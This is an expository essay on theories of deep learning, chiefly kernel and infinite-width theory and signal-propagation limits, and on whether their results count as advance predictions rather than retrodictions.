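# Theories of deep learning and the predictions they have made about trained networks

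## The five families of theory and what counts as an advance prediction

Deep learning is the branch of machine learning that trains artificial neural networks with many layers. Language models, image generators and most speech recognition rest on it. Engineers found its methods largely by trial and error, and theory still plays little part in their daily work. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) concede this in their otherwise optimistic paper, *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*. Theories of deep learning try to explain why these methods work. The more ambitious ones also try to predict, before anyone trains a network, some number or behaviour it will show.

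### Networks and training

A neural network is a mathematical function that takes in numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in an image, and passes them through a series of layers. Each layer consists of units called neurons. A neuron multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the results and applies a fixed nonlinear rule to the sum, such as replacing negative values with zero. The number of neurons in a layer is the network's width, and the number of layers is its depth. Theorists write the function as f(x; θ), where x is the input and θ is the list of all the weights, which can number from a handful to trillions. The values that the inner layers produce for an input are the network's internal representation of it.

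Training changes the weights. It begins from an initialisation, usually random numbers from a bell curve whose spread the engineer chooses. A loss function then scores how far the network's outputs lie from the desired ones, and gradient descent works out, for every weight, whether a small increase would raise or lower that loss. It moves all the weights a short way downhill and repeats:

θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η ∇L(θ(t))

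Here L is the loss, ∇L is its gradient (the list of slopes, one per weight), t counts the steps and η is the learning rate, which sets the length of each step. Weight decay also shrinks every weight by a small fixed proportion, ηλ, at each step, so a weight stays large only if training on the data keeps enlarging it.

A network with one weight shows both forces. Let f(x) = wx, let the desired output for x = 1 be 2, and let the loss be ½(w − 2)². Starting from w = 0.5, the gradient is −1.5, so with η = 0.1 the first step takes w to 0.65, and further steps bring it closer to 2. With weight decay of λ = 0.1, the two forces balance where (w − 2) + 0.1w = 0, at w ≈ 1.82, which gives a slightly worse fit with a smaller weight. Engineers call the settings they choose, such as η and λ, hyperparameters.

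Even a lookup table can achieve a low loss on the training examples. The harder goal is generalisation, which is good performance on examples not used in training. Its opposite is overfitting, which *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2023) describes as a model picking up the noise in its examples at the expense of the signal. The standard safeguard against overfitting is a test set, which is held back during training and ideally used only once. A learning curve plots the error or loss on a test set against the amount of training data.

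### What each family leaves out

An experimenter can record every weight and gradient in this process and read the update rule in the code. But the network, data and learning rule interact nonlinearly and involve enormous numbers of variables, and Simon and colleagues see this complexity as the obstacle to prediction. Nguyen (2026), in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, likewise attributes the limits of prediction to the intelligibility of the systems, since in deep learning, unlike in physics, the mathematical model and the object of study are the same thing. A theory therefore has to omit some of the detail.

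Kernel and infinite-width theories describe networks in the limit where every layer becomes infinitely wide. In one version of the limit, called the lazy regime, each weight moves so little during training that the internal representations barely change. The network then acts as a kernel, a fixed function that scores how similar two inputs are, and theorists can use it to compute the trained network's predictions and hence its test error. Other versions rescale the initial weights and learning rates so that the representations do change to suit the task, which is called feature learning. With these versions, theorists aim to compute which settings keep a network trainable as it grows.

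Physicists use statistical mechanics to calculate the pressure of a gas without following each molecule. To apply the method to networks, theorists replace real data with random data that share a few known statistics, let the number of examples grow in proportion to the size of the problem, and compute averages. They usually use it to predict the learning curve.

Effective field theory, a technique from particle physics, starts from the infinite-width limit and adds corrections for finite width as a series in powers of one over the width. These corrections accumulate from layer to layer, so the ratio of depth to width determines how much they matter. Its practitioners hope to calculate how networks of realistic width and depth behave at initialisation and during training, and how deep a network of a given width should be.

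Singular learning theory comes from Bayesian statistics, which weighs every setting of the weights by its fit to the data instead of following one path of decreasing loss. Many settings of a neural network compute the same function, so the best settings form valleys and crossings. The textbook formulas fail there because they assume a single bowl-shaped minimum. The theory measures a solution's complexity with the local learning coefficient (LLC), which describes how fast the volume of nearby weights with nearly the same loss shrinks as the permitted extra loss falls. Theorists hope to use the LLC to compute which solution a network settles on and when it changes to another.

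Circuit accounts identify a part of a network, called a circuit, that carries out an identifiable computation, such as copying a name from earlier in a sentence. They do this without taking a limit. Researchers who know the computation can predict what the network should return for untested inputs. They can also compare the efficiency of two competing circuits to argue which will dominate as training continues.

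The families overlap. Effective field theory extends kernel theory, and statistical mechanics supplies many of the formulas for the test error of kernels. Simon and colleagues mainly distinguish a "physics" of learning, which computes coarse averages over the training process, from the study of internal parts such as circuits, which they liken to biology.

### Novelty in time and novelty in use

Philosophers have disagreed since at least the 1840s about whether a theory deserves more credit for predicting a result than for being fitted to one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) traces the disagreement to William Whewell, who held that a theory cannot get a surprising result right by chance, and John Stuart Mill, who thought such successes would impress only "the ignorant vulgar". Around 1970, Imre Lakatos made novelty in time the test, arguing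 that a research programme progresses if its successive theories predict facts that nobody had expected.

Under that standard, the value of evidence depends on when it became known. Elie Zahar proposed in 1973 that a fact is novel if it was not part of the problem that guided how the theory was built. His example was the slow drift of Mercury's orbit. Astronomers knew about the drift long before general relativity, but on Zahar's account Einstein did not use it to build the theory. Gardner later called this idea use-novelty. Evidence is use-novel for a theory if the theorist did not build the theory to fit it, whether or not anyone knew of it at the time.

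Critics replied that the strength of evidence should not depend on what a theorist was thinking. John Worrall's answer is the most useful one for deep learning, because a reader can apply it to a page of equations. The core of a theory leaves some free parameters open, which are numbers that must be set from data. For example, the wave theory of light does not fix the wavelength of sodium light. If a physicist computes that wavelength from the fringes in a two-slit experiment, those fringes give no independent support to the idea that light is a wave. If the same wavelength then gives the right pattern for a single slit, the core does gain support. The test is whether the theory needed the datum to set a parameter. Worrall (2014), in *Prediction and accommodation revisited*, explicitly denies that it matters whether the datum or the theory came first.

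Hitchcock and Sober (2004), in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, trace the suspicion of after-the-fact theories to overfitting, the problem that test sets guard against. They imagine Penny, who builds a theory on the first part of the data and predicts the rest, and Annie, who builds a theory to fit all the data. If a reader can inspect both theories and count their adjustable parameters, knowing how each theory was built adds no further evidence. A standard score, the log-probability of the data under the best-fitting version of the theory minus the number of adjustable parameters, already corrects for the flexibility Annie used. If the reader cannot see how Annie arrived at her theory, only Penny's success is evidence against overfitting. A deep learning paper tends to fall between the two cases because it shows the final formula but not the versions that were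 tried and dropped.

There are respectable arguments for caring less about whether a prediction came before the data. John Maynard Keynes thought the virtue of prediction "altogether imaginary", because a hypothesis proposed in advance usually has some independent ground, and that ground supports it. Dellsén (2025), in *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation*, argues that accommodation has an advantage over prediction, since a theory that accommodates its data gives less reason to suspect that someone manipulated them in its favour. Both points have force here. A formula derived from the gradient descent equation, with no free parameter, that matches a curve someone else published years earlier deserves more credit than a lucky guess made in advance.

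An advance prediction is a result that someone derives from a theory before anyone has observed it, or without using the observation to build the theory. A retrodiction is a derivation of something already known when the theory was built. A known result can count as an advance prediction only if the theorist shows that the theory can be built without it.

### Derived values and extended curves

A forecast can be made before the result is known without being derived from any theory. Suppose a network's test error is 0.40 after training on 1,000 examples and 0.20 after 10,000. An engineer assumes that error falls as a power of the amount of data, fits the power (the scaling exponent, here about 0.30) to those two points, and forecasts an error of 0.10 for 100,000 examples. The forecast may well come true, but the exponent came from the network's own results. If the second error had been 0.30,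 the same procedure would have forecast 0.225.

Now suppose a theorist computes an exponent of 0.30 from the statistics of the data alone, before training anything. The theorist then needs only one measurement, the 0.40, to set the height of the curve. The theory predicts 0.20 at 10,000 examples and 0.10 at 100,000, so a measured 0.30 at 10,000 would refute it. The engineer and the theorist predict the same value for the largest run, but only the theorist has explained why the curve has that slope.

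Nguyen lists infinite-width limits and fitted scaling laws as deep learning's two main predictive frameworks. They may be equally useful for planning a large training run, but as evidence for a theory they differ in how much of the prediction is derived rather than fitted to data. Plenty of work falls in between, with the form of an equation derived and one or two of its constants fitted.

### The order of events

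In deep learning, one group commonly develops a theory, tests it and reports both in one paper, whereas in physics the theorist and the experimenter are often different people who publish at different times. A small network trains in minutes, so a theorist can see the result, find an error such as a missing factor of two, and correct the derivation the same day. There is nothing wrong with working like this, but the paper seldom shows whether the derivation or the experiment came first, so readers have to rely on the authors' account.

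Researchers have complained about this habit for years. *HARK Side of Deep Learning* (2019) describes the practice of presenting an afterthought as the original hypothesis as a recurrent trend in deep learning. Its title comes from "hypothesising after the results are known". *Position* (2024), an essay on empirical method, makes the milder claim that most experimental work in machine learning is exploratory but researchers present it as confirmation. Even researchers who make their predictions before seeing the results can choose how to test them. Hofman and colleagues recall a study of how many reposts a social media post will receive. With the same data and model, accuracy is close to 100% if the task is to say whether a post will reach ten reposts, but the model accounts for about 35% of the variation if the task is to predict the number. A theorist who picks the network, the dataset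 and the measure of agreement has at least as much freedom.

Researchers in medicine and psychology address this problem with preregistration, recording their hypotheses and analysis plan in a time-stamped registry before they collect data. Machine learning researchers have tried this on a small scale. For a workshop at a computer vision conference, Henriques, Albanie and colleagues (2019), in *Should We Preregister Experiments In Computer Vision?*, asked for written proposals with "no experiments" by 15 July and set aside August to October for running the experiments. NeurIPS, one of the field's largest conferences, hosted *The pre-registration experiment* in 2020 and a full review cycle the year after, whose organisers wrote in *The pre-registration workshop* that the community still had little experience of the practice. Van Miltenburg, van der Lee and Krahmer (2021), in *Preregistering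 NLP Research*, urged language researchers to adopt registered reports, where reviewers judge the plan before any results exist. Hofman and colleagues tested a two-stage template on working researchers, with one form before training and one before testing, and concluded that several of them might otherwise have produced biased estimates. These schemes focused more on new methods and their scores than on theories of training.

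More recently, some researchers have begun to commit predictions about networks to version control, software that keeps a dated history of every file. This makes failed predictions harder to leave out of a paper. *Natural Ungrokking* (Li and Sreedhar, 2026) registered 42 predictions this way in a study of which grammatical rules small language models, with 11.5 million weights, keep until the end of training. Of these, 22 passed, 12 failed and 8 could not be scored. The broad claim that rules with frequent support in the training text survive held up across the main set of runs, but the quantitative theory behind it did not. That theory ranked rules by the ratio of evidence for the rule to evidence for the competing pattern. The ratio correlated with survival at +0.8 under one data budget and −0.5 under two others, with only three or four groups of test items in each comparison.

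Lu (2026), in *Pre-registered tests of solid-state-physics-inspired LLM compression*, applied ideas from solid-state physics to language models. Lu registered the predictions in advance, reasoning that physics offers enough frameworks to fit an analogy to almost any feature after the fact. Of the four ideas that reached a pilot test, three failed and one gave a mixed result. One of the failed predictions required a correlation of at least 0.65, and the test found 0.016. The verdicts deserve caution because the paper is a single-author preprint and an autonomous AI agent ran the computations. Still, it shows that pre-registration does not catch bugs. One check passed as registered, with a correlation of 0.52, but the correlation fell to 0.05 once Lu removed filler positions that had contaminated the measurements.

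Some time stamps are easier to verify than others. Version-control software normally takes its dates from the author's own computer, and an outsider can confirm them only if a public copy existed early enough. *Do Active SAE Feature Planes Carry More Holonomy?* (2026), a study of Google's Gemma model whose result was the opposite of its prediction, has a public repository with its full history. *Message capacity and claim wording set the transition points of collective truth-finding* (2026), a study of groups of language models, states that its registrations are local files and not entries in a third-party registry. That study also contains both kinds of novelty. It registered a value of 0.435 ± 0.03 for one quantity before the group experiments. It computed other predictions after those experiments, using only measurements on single agents, so these can be novel only in use.

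### Five questions for each case

Most of the predictions in the cases below were not registered, so readers have to work out from the information in the papers whether each one counts as an advance prediction. Each case ends with answers to the same five questions.

1. Did anyone know the outcome beforehand? The best evidence that nobody did is a derivation published before the experiment, by different people. Where the outcome was common knowledge, the question becomes whether the theory needed it.

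2. What did the researchers measure on trained networks and feed in? Some theories take in only the statistics of the data, or quantities available at initialisation. Others need a constant from a few training runs, and some fit several free parameters to the very curve they claim to explain.

3. Was the target a training statistic, internal structure or input-output behaviour? A training statistic is a summary number about learning, such as the test loss or the best learning rate. Internal structure means the weights, representations or circuits. Input-output behaviour is what the network returns for particular inputs. Success with one does not carry over to the others: a theory can give the average error to three digits and be silent on which images the network gets wrong.

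4. How large and realistic were the networks? A two-layer network on random data is a long way from a language model trained on text, and Nguyen notes that deep learning has few theories that extrapolate reliably to regimes far from the one where they arose.

5. How close was the match, and has anyone independent repeated it? A prediction that the error will rise rather than fall can come true by luck about half the time, while a whole curve matched to within a few per cent, with nothing fitted, is hard to get by accident. Repetition by people with no stake in the theory also tests the choices that its authors made, of network, of dataset and of what to count as agreement.

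## Kernel theory: predicting the test error of very wide networks

In the infinite-width limit, kernel theory can predict a network's learning curve from a description of the dataset and the network's design, without anyone training the network. The calculation works very well for networks close to that limit, but most networks engineers train are not close to it.

### Wide networks before training

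Radford Neal took the first step in 1994 by analyzing an untrained network with random weights and a single hidden layer of N neurons. For any input, the output is a sum of N independent random contributions, each scaled by 1/√N so that the total's typical size doesn't grow or shrink with N. By the central limit theorem, this sum follows a bell curve when N is large. The outputs for two different inputs follow a joint bell curve, and their correlation is stronger when the inputs are more similar. Statisticians call such a random function a Gaussian process, and the formula for its correlations is a kernel.

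The forum essay *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)* reports that Lee and colleagues and, independently, Matthews and colleagues had extended Neal's result to deep networks by 2018. According to a reader's comment under the essay, Lee and colleagues made the layers infinitely wide one at a time, while Matthews and colleagues widened them all together, which is harder to analyse but closer to what an engineer does when enlarging a network.

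The kernel of a deep network follows from its design, one layer at a time:

Σ₁(x, x′) = x·x′/n₀ + β²

Σₗ₊₁(x, x′) = E[φ(u) φ(u′)] + β²

Here n₀ is the number of values in an input, β sets the size of the constants that neurons add to their sums, and φ is the nonlinear rule. E is an average over two normally distributed variables, u and u′, whose covariances come from the previous layer.

### Why training becomes kernel regression

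These results describe only untrained networks. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, extended the theory to training. The argument is easiest to follow if the weights θ stay close to their starting values θ₀, so that a straight-line approximation holds:

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀)·(θ − θ₀)

In this formula ∇f lists the slopes of the network's output, one per weight. The approximation is linear in the weights but can still be a complicated function of the input x. Now let the loss be half the sum of the squared errors on the training examples xⱼ, whose desired outputs are yⱼ. One step of gradient descent moves the weights by −η Σⱼ (f(xⱼ) − yⱼ) ∇f(xⱼ; θ₀). Substituting this into the straight-line formula gives the change in the output at any input x:

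Δf(x) = −η Σⱼ K(x, xⱼ) (f(xⱼ) − yⱼ), where K(x, x′) = ∇f(x; θ₀)·∇f(x′; θ₀)

K is the neural tangent kernel (NTK). It measures how much a correction at one input changes the output at another. The individual weights no longer appear in the equation, so a theorist who knows K can follow the outputs directly. If the steps are small and K stays fixed, the training errors shrink to zero and the network ends at

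f(x) = f₀(x) + k(x)ᵀ 𝐊⁻¹ (y − f₀)

where k(x) lists the kernel values between x and each training example, 𝐊 is the table of kernel values between the training examples, y lists the desired outputs, and f₀ is the untrained network's output. Apart from that starting output, this is kernel regression, a standard statistical method that needs no gradient descent at all.

Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler proved that K does stay fixed in the infinite-width limit. It stays fixed because each neuron hardly changes during training, a situation called the lazy regime. In a network with one hidden layer of N neurons, training moves each output weight by about 1/√N, or about a hundredth when N is 10,000. Each of these moves changes the output by about 1/N, and the N small changes add up to a change of ordinary size.

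The forum essay claims that only the last layer's weights move noticeably in this limit. Jacot and colleagues give a formula that shows a larger role for the earlier layers:

Θₗ₊₁ = Θₗ · Σ̇ₗ₊₁ + Σₗ₊₁

Θ is the limiting NTK, and Σ̇ is the average from the earlier recursion with φ replaced by its derivative. The last layer contributes the final term, and all the layers below it contribute the product. In a network with one hidden layer, no biases, ReLU activations, and inputs scaled so that Σ₁(x, x) = 1, each part contributes 0.5 for two identical inputs, so the kernel equals 1. The kernel is about 0.16 for perpendicular inputs and 0 for opposite inputs. A correction that raises the output at one input by 1 therefore raises the output at a perpendicular input by about 0.16.

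### The formula for the test error

To find the test error, theorists break the target function into patterns called eigenfunctions, or modes. Averaging a mode over the data, weighted by the kernel, gives the same mode multiplied by its eigenvalue λᵢ. Jacot and colleagues showed that the error in a mode decays during training as e^(−λᵢt), so it shrinks fastest in modes with large eigenvalues. Stopping training early can therefore leave out modes with small eigenvalues that mostly fit noise.

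The remaining problem is how many examples each mode requires. In 2001, before the NTK was introduced, Peter Sollich derived an estimate of the average test error from the eigenvalues. *Spectrum Dependent Learning Curves in Kernel Regression and Wide Neural Networks* (Bordelon, Canatar and Pehlevan, 2020) separated the error into modes and applied the result to wide networks. The paper derived the same result in two ways, first by adding examples one at a time and turning the steps into a differential equation, and then by the replica method, a technique from statistical mechanics for averaging over random training sets. *Spectral Bias and Task-Model Alignment Explain Generalization in Kernel Regression* (Canatar, Bordelon and Pehlevan, 2020) then gave a version for any kernel and data distribution, with noisy labels.

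Simon, Dickens and colleagues (2021), in *The Eigenlearning Framework*, found a simpler derivation and notation. For n training examples, with no extra penalty on complicated solutions (no "ridge"), the equations are

n = Σᵢ λᵢ/(λᵢ + κ)

Lᵢ = λᵢ/(λᵢ + κ)

test error = n/(n − Σᵢ Lᵢ²) × [Σᵢ (1 − Lᵢ)² vᵢ² + ε²]

The first equation determines κ, a threshold that falls as n grows. The network learns a fraction Lᵢ of mode i, which is close to 1 if λᵢ is far above κ and close to 0 if λᵢ is far below it. The target has size vᵢ in mode i, and the label noise, which here affects the test labels too, has variance ε². The multiplier in front measures overfitting.

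The fractions Lᵢ sum to exactly n, so each new example adds one unit of learning, which is divided among the modes. Simon, Dickens and colleagues proved this conservation law for every training set. They did not prove the formula for the test error, which relies on the common assumption in this area that replacing the kernel's features with independent, normally distributed variables does not change the result.

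Suppose a kernel has one mode with λ = 1, ten with λ = 0.1 and a thousand with λ = 0.001. At κ = 0.1, the strong mode has L = 0.91, each middle mode has 0.5 and each weak mode has 0.0099. The sum of L over all modes is 0.91 + 5 + 9.9 = 15.8, which corresponds to about 16 examples. The sum of L² is 3.42, so the multiplier is 15.8/(15.8 − 3.42) = 1.28. For a noiseless target of unit size in one middle mode, the test error is 1.28 × (1 − 0.5)² = 0.32. At κ = 0.01, which requires about 101 examples, the test error falls to 0.01.

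| | 16 examples | 101 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold κ | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Overfitting multiplier | 1.28 | 1.21 |
| Error, target in the λ = 1 mode | 0.011 | 0.0001 |
| Error, target in a λ = 0.1 mode | 0.32 | 0.01 |
| Error, target in a λ = 0.001 mode | 1.25 | 1.00 |

A predictor that always returns zero has an error of 1 on each of these targets. With 16 training examples, kernel regression does worse than that on a weak mode because it fits the weak pattern using stronger ones. Simon, Dickens and colleagues showed that the error on a mode rises at first if λᵢ is below Σλ²/(2Σλ), which is 0.18 here. The first training example therefore slightly increases the error even on the middle modes. Earlier papers had plotted such rises, so this result is a retrodiction.

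The multiplier also explains double descent, in which the error rises to a peak and then falls again. For 100 modes with equal eigenvalues, a target of unit size and noise with variance 0.1, the formula gives a test error of 0.7 with 50 examples, 1.1 with 90 and about 10 with 99. Near 100 examples, the predictor can only just fit every noisy label exactly, and its output varies wildly between the training points as a result. Researchers knew about double descent before these papers, but the calculation gives the peak without any parameter fitted to it.

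### Tests on images and finite networks

Canatar, Bordelon and Pehlevan tested their formula on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Using the NTK of a two-layer network, they computed learning curves for two tasks, telling 0s from 1s and telling 8s from 9s. The tasks had similar eigenvalues, but more of the 0-or-1 target lay in the strongest modes, and the theory correctly predicted that its error would fall faster. They also tested another kernel on MNIST and on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. With noisy labels, the predicted curves followed the measured ones as the error rose to a peak and then fell. Canatar and colleagues averaged the measured errors over many trials and describe their agreement with the theory as "excellent".

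These experiments test the formula for kernel regression. To test whether a real network behaves like kernel regression, Canatar and colleagues also trained a network with 50,000 hidden neurons on artificial inputs of 25 numbers each. Its test error matched the theory up to a certain number of examples and then diverged, because beyond that point 50,000 neurons were too few for the infinite-width approximation to hold.

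Simon, Dickens and colleagues used smaller networks, with four hidden layers of 500 neurons. They tested targets on artificial data and two-class problems from MNIST and CIFAR-10, and found "good agreement in all cases". In one experiment they reduced the width to as few as 20 neurons, and the results still matched the theory. For larger problems they cite Wei and colleagues (2022), who found that similar equations worked for CIFAR-100 with kernels taken from ResNets, a common type of image network. That result again concerns kernel regression, so it does not show that the ResNets themselves follow the curve.

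The same theory offers an explanation of the "deep bootstrap", which Nakkiran and colleagues reported in 2020. Networks trained for the same number of steps on training sets of different sizes have similar test errors, unless the network has already fit the smaller set. Simon, Dickens and colleagues treated early stopping as a ridge penalty and found two stages, one in which training time limits the error and one in which the amount of data does. Their kernel curves for MNIST have the same shape as curves from a ResNet on CIFAR-10. The comparison is qualitative, and the effect was known before they explained it.

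All these calculations require the eigenvalues and the sizes vᵢ. To obtain them, researchers usually build a large table of kernel values from a large labelled sample and decompose it numerically. This is a practical weakness, because someone with that much labelled data could often just train on it. Theorists call the formula an "omniscient" estimator because it assumes full knowledge of the data distribution and the target.

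### Predicting the curve from the data alone

Karkada, Turnbull and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Kernel Regression Learning Curves from Only Raw Data Statistics*, removed the need to build the table. They start from the covariance of the data, which describes how much the inputs vary in each direction and which values vary together. Let γ₁, γ₂ and so on be the variances along the main directions. For kernels that give the same result when all inputs rotate together, they propose that every mode is close to a Hermite polynomial, a standard polynomial suited to bell-curve data. Its eigenvalue is

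λ = c_ℓ × γ₁^α₁ × γ₂^α₂ × …

where α₁, α₂ and so on are the powers of each direction in the polynomial, ℓ is their sum, and c_ℓ comes from the formula for the kernel.

For example, suppose a kernel's c_ℓ falls by a factor of ten with each degree, and the data has variances of 1 and 0.5 in two directions. Up to a common factor, the linear modes have eigenvalues of 0.1 in the first direction and 0.05 in the second. The quadratic modes have eigenvalues of 0.01 for the first direction, 0.005 for the product of the two, and 0.0025 for the second direction. Kernel regression learns modes with larger eigenvalues first, so we can predict the order without knowing the labels.

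Karkada and colleagues proved the proposal for Gaussian (bell-curve) data in two limiting cases. Real images are not Gaussian, so the team also compared the proposed eigenvalues and modes with numerical ones, and the predicted learning curves with measured ones, on three image datasets: CIFAR-5m, SVHN (photographs of digits) and ImageNet. The predicted learning curves matched the measured ones well, including the number of examples needed to bring the error below 0.5 for various artificial targets. For the real labels, the method still needs labelled data to decompose the target into polynomials. Because the data are slightly non-Gaussian, the simplest decomposition overestimated some components, so the team added a correction that removes the overlap between polynomials.

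They also looked for conditions that break the proposal and found that it fails when the kernel is too narrow for the spread of the data and, for some kernels, when the data vary in too few directions. Its predictions also get worse as datasets become simpler, from CIFAR to SVHN to MNIST to ordinary tables of numbers, because complex images are closer to a bell curve along each direction. It is unusual for a theory of learning to work better on photographs than on handwritten digits, and this pattern makes the ImageNet results more credible.

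In the most surprising test, Karkada and colleagues trained three-layer networks in the feature-learning regime, where the kernel changes during training. They trained on one polynomial target at a time and measured how long each took to reach an error of 0.1. The eigenvalues correctly predicted the order in which the targets would reach that error, from fastest to slowest. But the training time grew as 1/√λ, where λ is the eigenvalue, whereas a fixed kernel needs a time proportional to 1/λ. A mode with an eigenvalue 100 times smaller therefore took about ten times as long to learn, instead of the 100 times expected for a fixed kernel.

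### The cost of frozen features

A fixed kernel cannot adapt to a target that depends on only a small part of its input. Suppose each input has 100 independent values with equal variance, and the target is a quadratic function of a single direction. A rotation-invariant kernel assigns the same eigenvalue to all of the quadratic modes, of which there are roughly 5,000, so it needs thousands of examples to learn any one of them. For a cubic target, there are about 170,000 cubic modes. A feature-learning network can turn its weights towards the relevant direction, and theorists have proved that it needs fewer examples for targets of this type. The 2026 survey of the field by Simon and colleagues cites Ghorbani and colleagues (2020) among the evidence that estimates of the data required are often too high when they are based on linearised networks.

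Vyas, Bansal and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of the NTK for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, measured the gap on images. They trained a small convolutional network, which applies the same weights across different parts of a picture, to tell dogs from horses in CIFAR-5m. They compared it with its infinite-width NTK and with the NTK of the finite network at its starting weights. All three used the same optimiser and a scaling under which they must agree at infinite width. The test error fell with the amount of data as a power law, with these exponents:

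| Model | Scaling exponent | Extra data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|
| Trained network | 0.307 | about 10 times |
| Infinite-width NTK | 0.213 | about 26 times |
| Finite network's initial NTK | 0.185 | about 42 times |

Because the exponents differ, the network's advantage would keep growing with the dataset if the power laws continued. Vyas and colleagues changed the learning rate, the optimiser and the stopping rule, and the network's exponent stayed above the infinite-width NTK's each time. The exponent was 0.276 for a network of width 16 and 0.279 for one of width 1,024.

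Width alone does not determine whether a network is lazy, so those widths do not necessarily contradict the theory's earlier successes, including the agreement that Simon, Dickens and colleagues found down to 20 neurons. Vyas and colleagues note that the equivalence applies when the width is much larger than the number of training examples, whereas practical networks usually have far more examples than neurons per layer. The 50,000-neuron network in the experiment by Canatar and colleagues also departed from the predicted curve as the training set grew.

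If a finite network outperforms the infinite one, and very wide networks must converge to the infinite one, then widening the finite network must eventually worsen its performance. Vyas and colleagues confirmed this prediction on CIFAR-5m with 4,000 examples, and observed a stronger decline on SVHN with 1,000 examples and widths of up to 4,096. The mathematics of the limit was correct, but ordinary networks performed better because they were far from it. The decline depends on how the weights scale with width, and under other scalings infinitely wide networks still learn features.

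Vyas and colleagues also tracked the kernel during training. For about the first 140 steps, or half a pass through the data, the network and its initial NTK had nearly the same test error. After that their errors diverged, and the kernel extracted from the network kept improving for most of the remaining training. A kernel taken from the finished network and fitted to the same examples performs about as well as the network. This kernel explains where the improvement lies, but it can't be used to predict the improvement because researchers must train the network to obtain it.

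### Fine-tuning language models

Engineers usually train a language model on a huge body of text and then fine-tune it by training it further on a smaller, more specific dataset. Simon and colleagues write that recent evidence suggests fine-tuning is close to linear, citing Malladi and colleagues (2023) and Ren and Sutherland (2025). This is plausible because a model that already has useful features may need only small changes to its weights. If so, the straight-line approximation could describe fine-tuning even though it fails for the original training.

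This would be a narrow success, because the theory would take the learned features as given and predict only the effect of a little more training. The kernel would come from the gradients of the already trained model, and nobody can compute it from the architecture and random starting weights, as Jacot and colleagues did for theirs.

There is also reason to doubt that the approximation would hold during long fine-tuning on a large dataset. Vyas and colleagues froze kernels from networks trained on 16,000 and 64,000 images. On further data, these kernels had exponents of only 0.103 and 0.097, against 0.307 for the full network. Small image classifiers are weak evidence about language models, but these results show that a network that starts with good features may still need to change them. The claim is most believable for short fine-tuning on tasks close to what the model already does.

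### Answers to the five questions

1. The learning curves qualify as advance predictions in the sense of use-novelty. Sollich's estimate dates from 2001 and the NTK from 2018, and neither needed the later image experiments. However, the teams that developed the modern formula also ran its main tests. In the 2025 work, the statement of contributions credits James Simon with guessing the form of the modes, running preliminary experiments and making the conjectures that became theorems. Double descent and the deep bootstrap were retrodictions.

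2. The researchers fed in no measurements from trained networks and fitted no free parameter to the learning curves. They did need the kernel, the eigenvalues and the target's size in each mode, which usually meant using a large labelled dataset. Karkada and colleagues replaced the numerical eigenvalues with the covariance of the data.

3. The main target was a training statistic, the average test error. The order in which feature-learning networks acquire polynomials is also a training statistic. Kernel regression can in principle give the output for each input, but these tests mostly compared averages.

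4. The networks were small or artificially wide, with widths from 20 to 50,000, and they learned artificial functions, digits or small photographs. The ImageNet results are for kernel regression. None of these experiments predicted the learning curve of a language model.

5. For kernel regression and sufficiently lazy networks, the theoretical curves run close to the measured points on several datasets, and different groups have reached equivalent formulas by different methods. For the ordinary image network that Vyas and colleagues trained, the infinite-width kernel's exponent was about 30% too low.

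## Feature-learning limits: predicting which networks train and which learning rate to use

Kernel theory fails for ordinary networks because their internal representations change during training. Theorists who allow for that change have been most successful at predicting how deep a network can be and still train, and how its learning rate should change as it gets wider.

### Two inputs in an untrained network

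The work on depth begins before training. Poole, Lahiri and colleagues (2016), in *Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos*, followed pairs of inputs through networks with random weights. Each weight comes from a bell curve with variance σ_w²/N, where N is the width, and each bias (the constant a neuron adds to its sum) from one with variance σ_b². In a wide layer, the average squared size of the neurons' sums, q, obeys a simple recursion:

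qₗ = σ_w² E[φ(√qₗ₋₁ z)²] + σ_b²

Here z is a standard bell-curve variable, and φ and E mean the same as in the kernel formulas. Within about four layers q settles at a fixed value q*. The correlation c between the sums for two different inputs then changes from layer to layer as

cₗ = (σ_w² E[φ(u₁) φ(u₂)] + σ_b²) / q*

where u₁ and u₂ have variance q* and correlation cₗ₋₁. This is the recursion for the kernel of an infinitely wide network, with σ_w² as an extra setting.

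Two identical inputs stay identical, so c = 1 always maps to itself. For two nearly identical inputs, the outcome depends on the slope of the recursion at that point:

χ = σ_w² E[φ′(√q* z)²]

If χ is below 1, the inputs become more alike at every layer, and Poole and colleagues call the network ordered. If χ is above 1, small differences grow, and they call it chaotic. In their simulations, networks with 1,000 neurons per layer followed the predicted values closely, and correlations took about 20 layers to settle.

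Schoenholz, Gilmer and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Information Propagation*, derived a depth scale from the recursion. Near its final value, the correlation covers a fixed fraction of the remaining distance at each layer. If the distance shrinks by a factor s per layer, then after l layers it is proportional to

sˡ = e^(−l/ξ), with ξ = −1/log s

In the ordered phase, s equals χ. The depth scale ξ is 9.5 layers at χ = 0.9, about 99 at χ = 0.99, and infinite at χ = 1. A network much deeper than ξ gives almost the same output for every input if it is ordered, and unrelated outputs for similar inputs if it is chaotic.

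Gradients follow a matching rule, in which their average squared size changes by a factor of χ per layer going backwards through the network. Over 100 layers, χ = 0.9 shrinks it to about 0.00003 of its starting value and χ = 1.1 multiplies it by about 14,000. Engineers had long known that gradients vanish or explode in deep networks, and the theory gives the rate. Schoenholz and colleagues measured this rate in networks with 240 layers of 300 neurons and found good agreement except close to χ = 1, where the finite width mattered.

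### Which depths train

Schoenholz and colleagues predicted that a network can train only if its depth is not much larger than ξ. They trained networks of 10 to 300 layers on MNIST and CIFAR-10, with σ_w² between 1 and 4, and recorded the training accuracy at each setting. The range of σ_w² at which networks trained narrowed towards the value where χ = 1 as depth increased, as predicted.

The theory does not give the exact position of the boundary. Schoenholz and colleagues drew curves at one to six times ξ over their first map, which showed MNIST networks after 200 training steps, and found that networks trained up to a depth of about 6ξ. They did not explain the factor of 6, so it is a free parameter. The 6ξ curve also followed the boundary for CIFAR-10, for much longer training on MNIST and for a different optimiser. These later maps are stronger evidence for the theory than the first,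 because the factor was not fitted to them.

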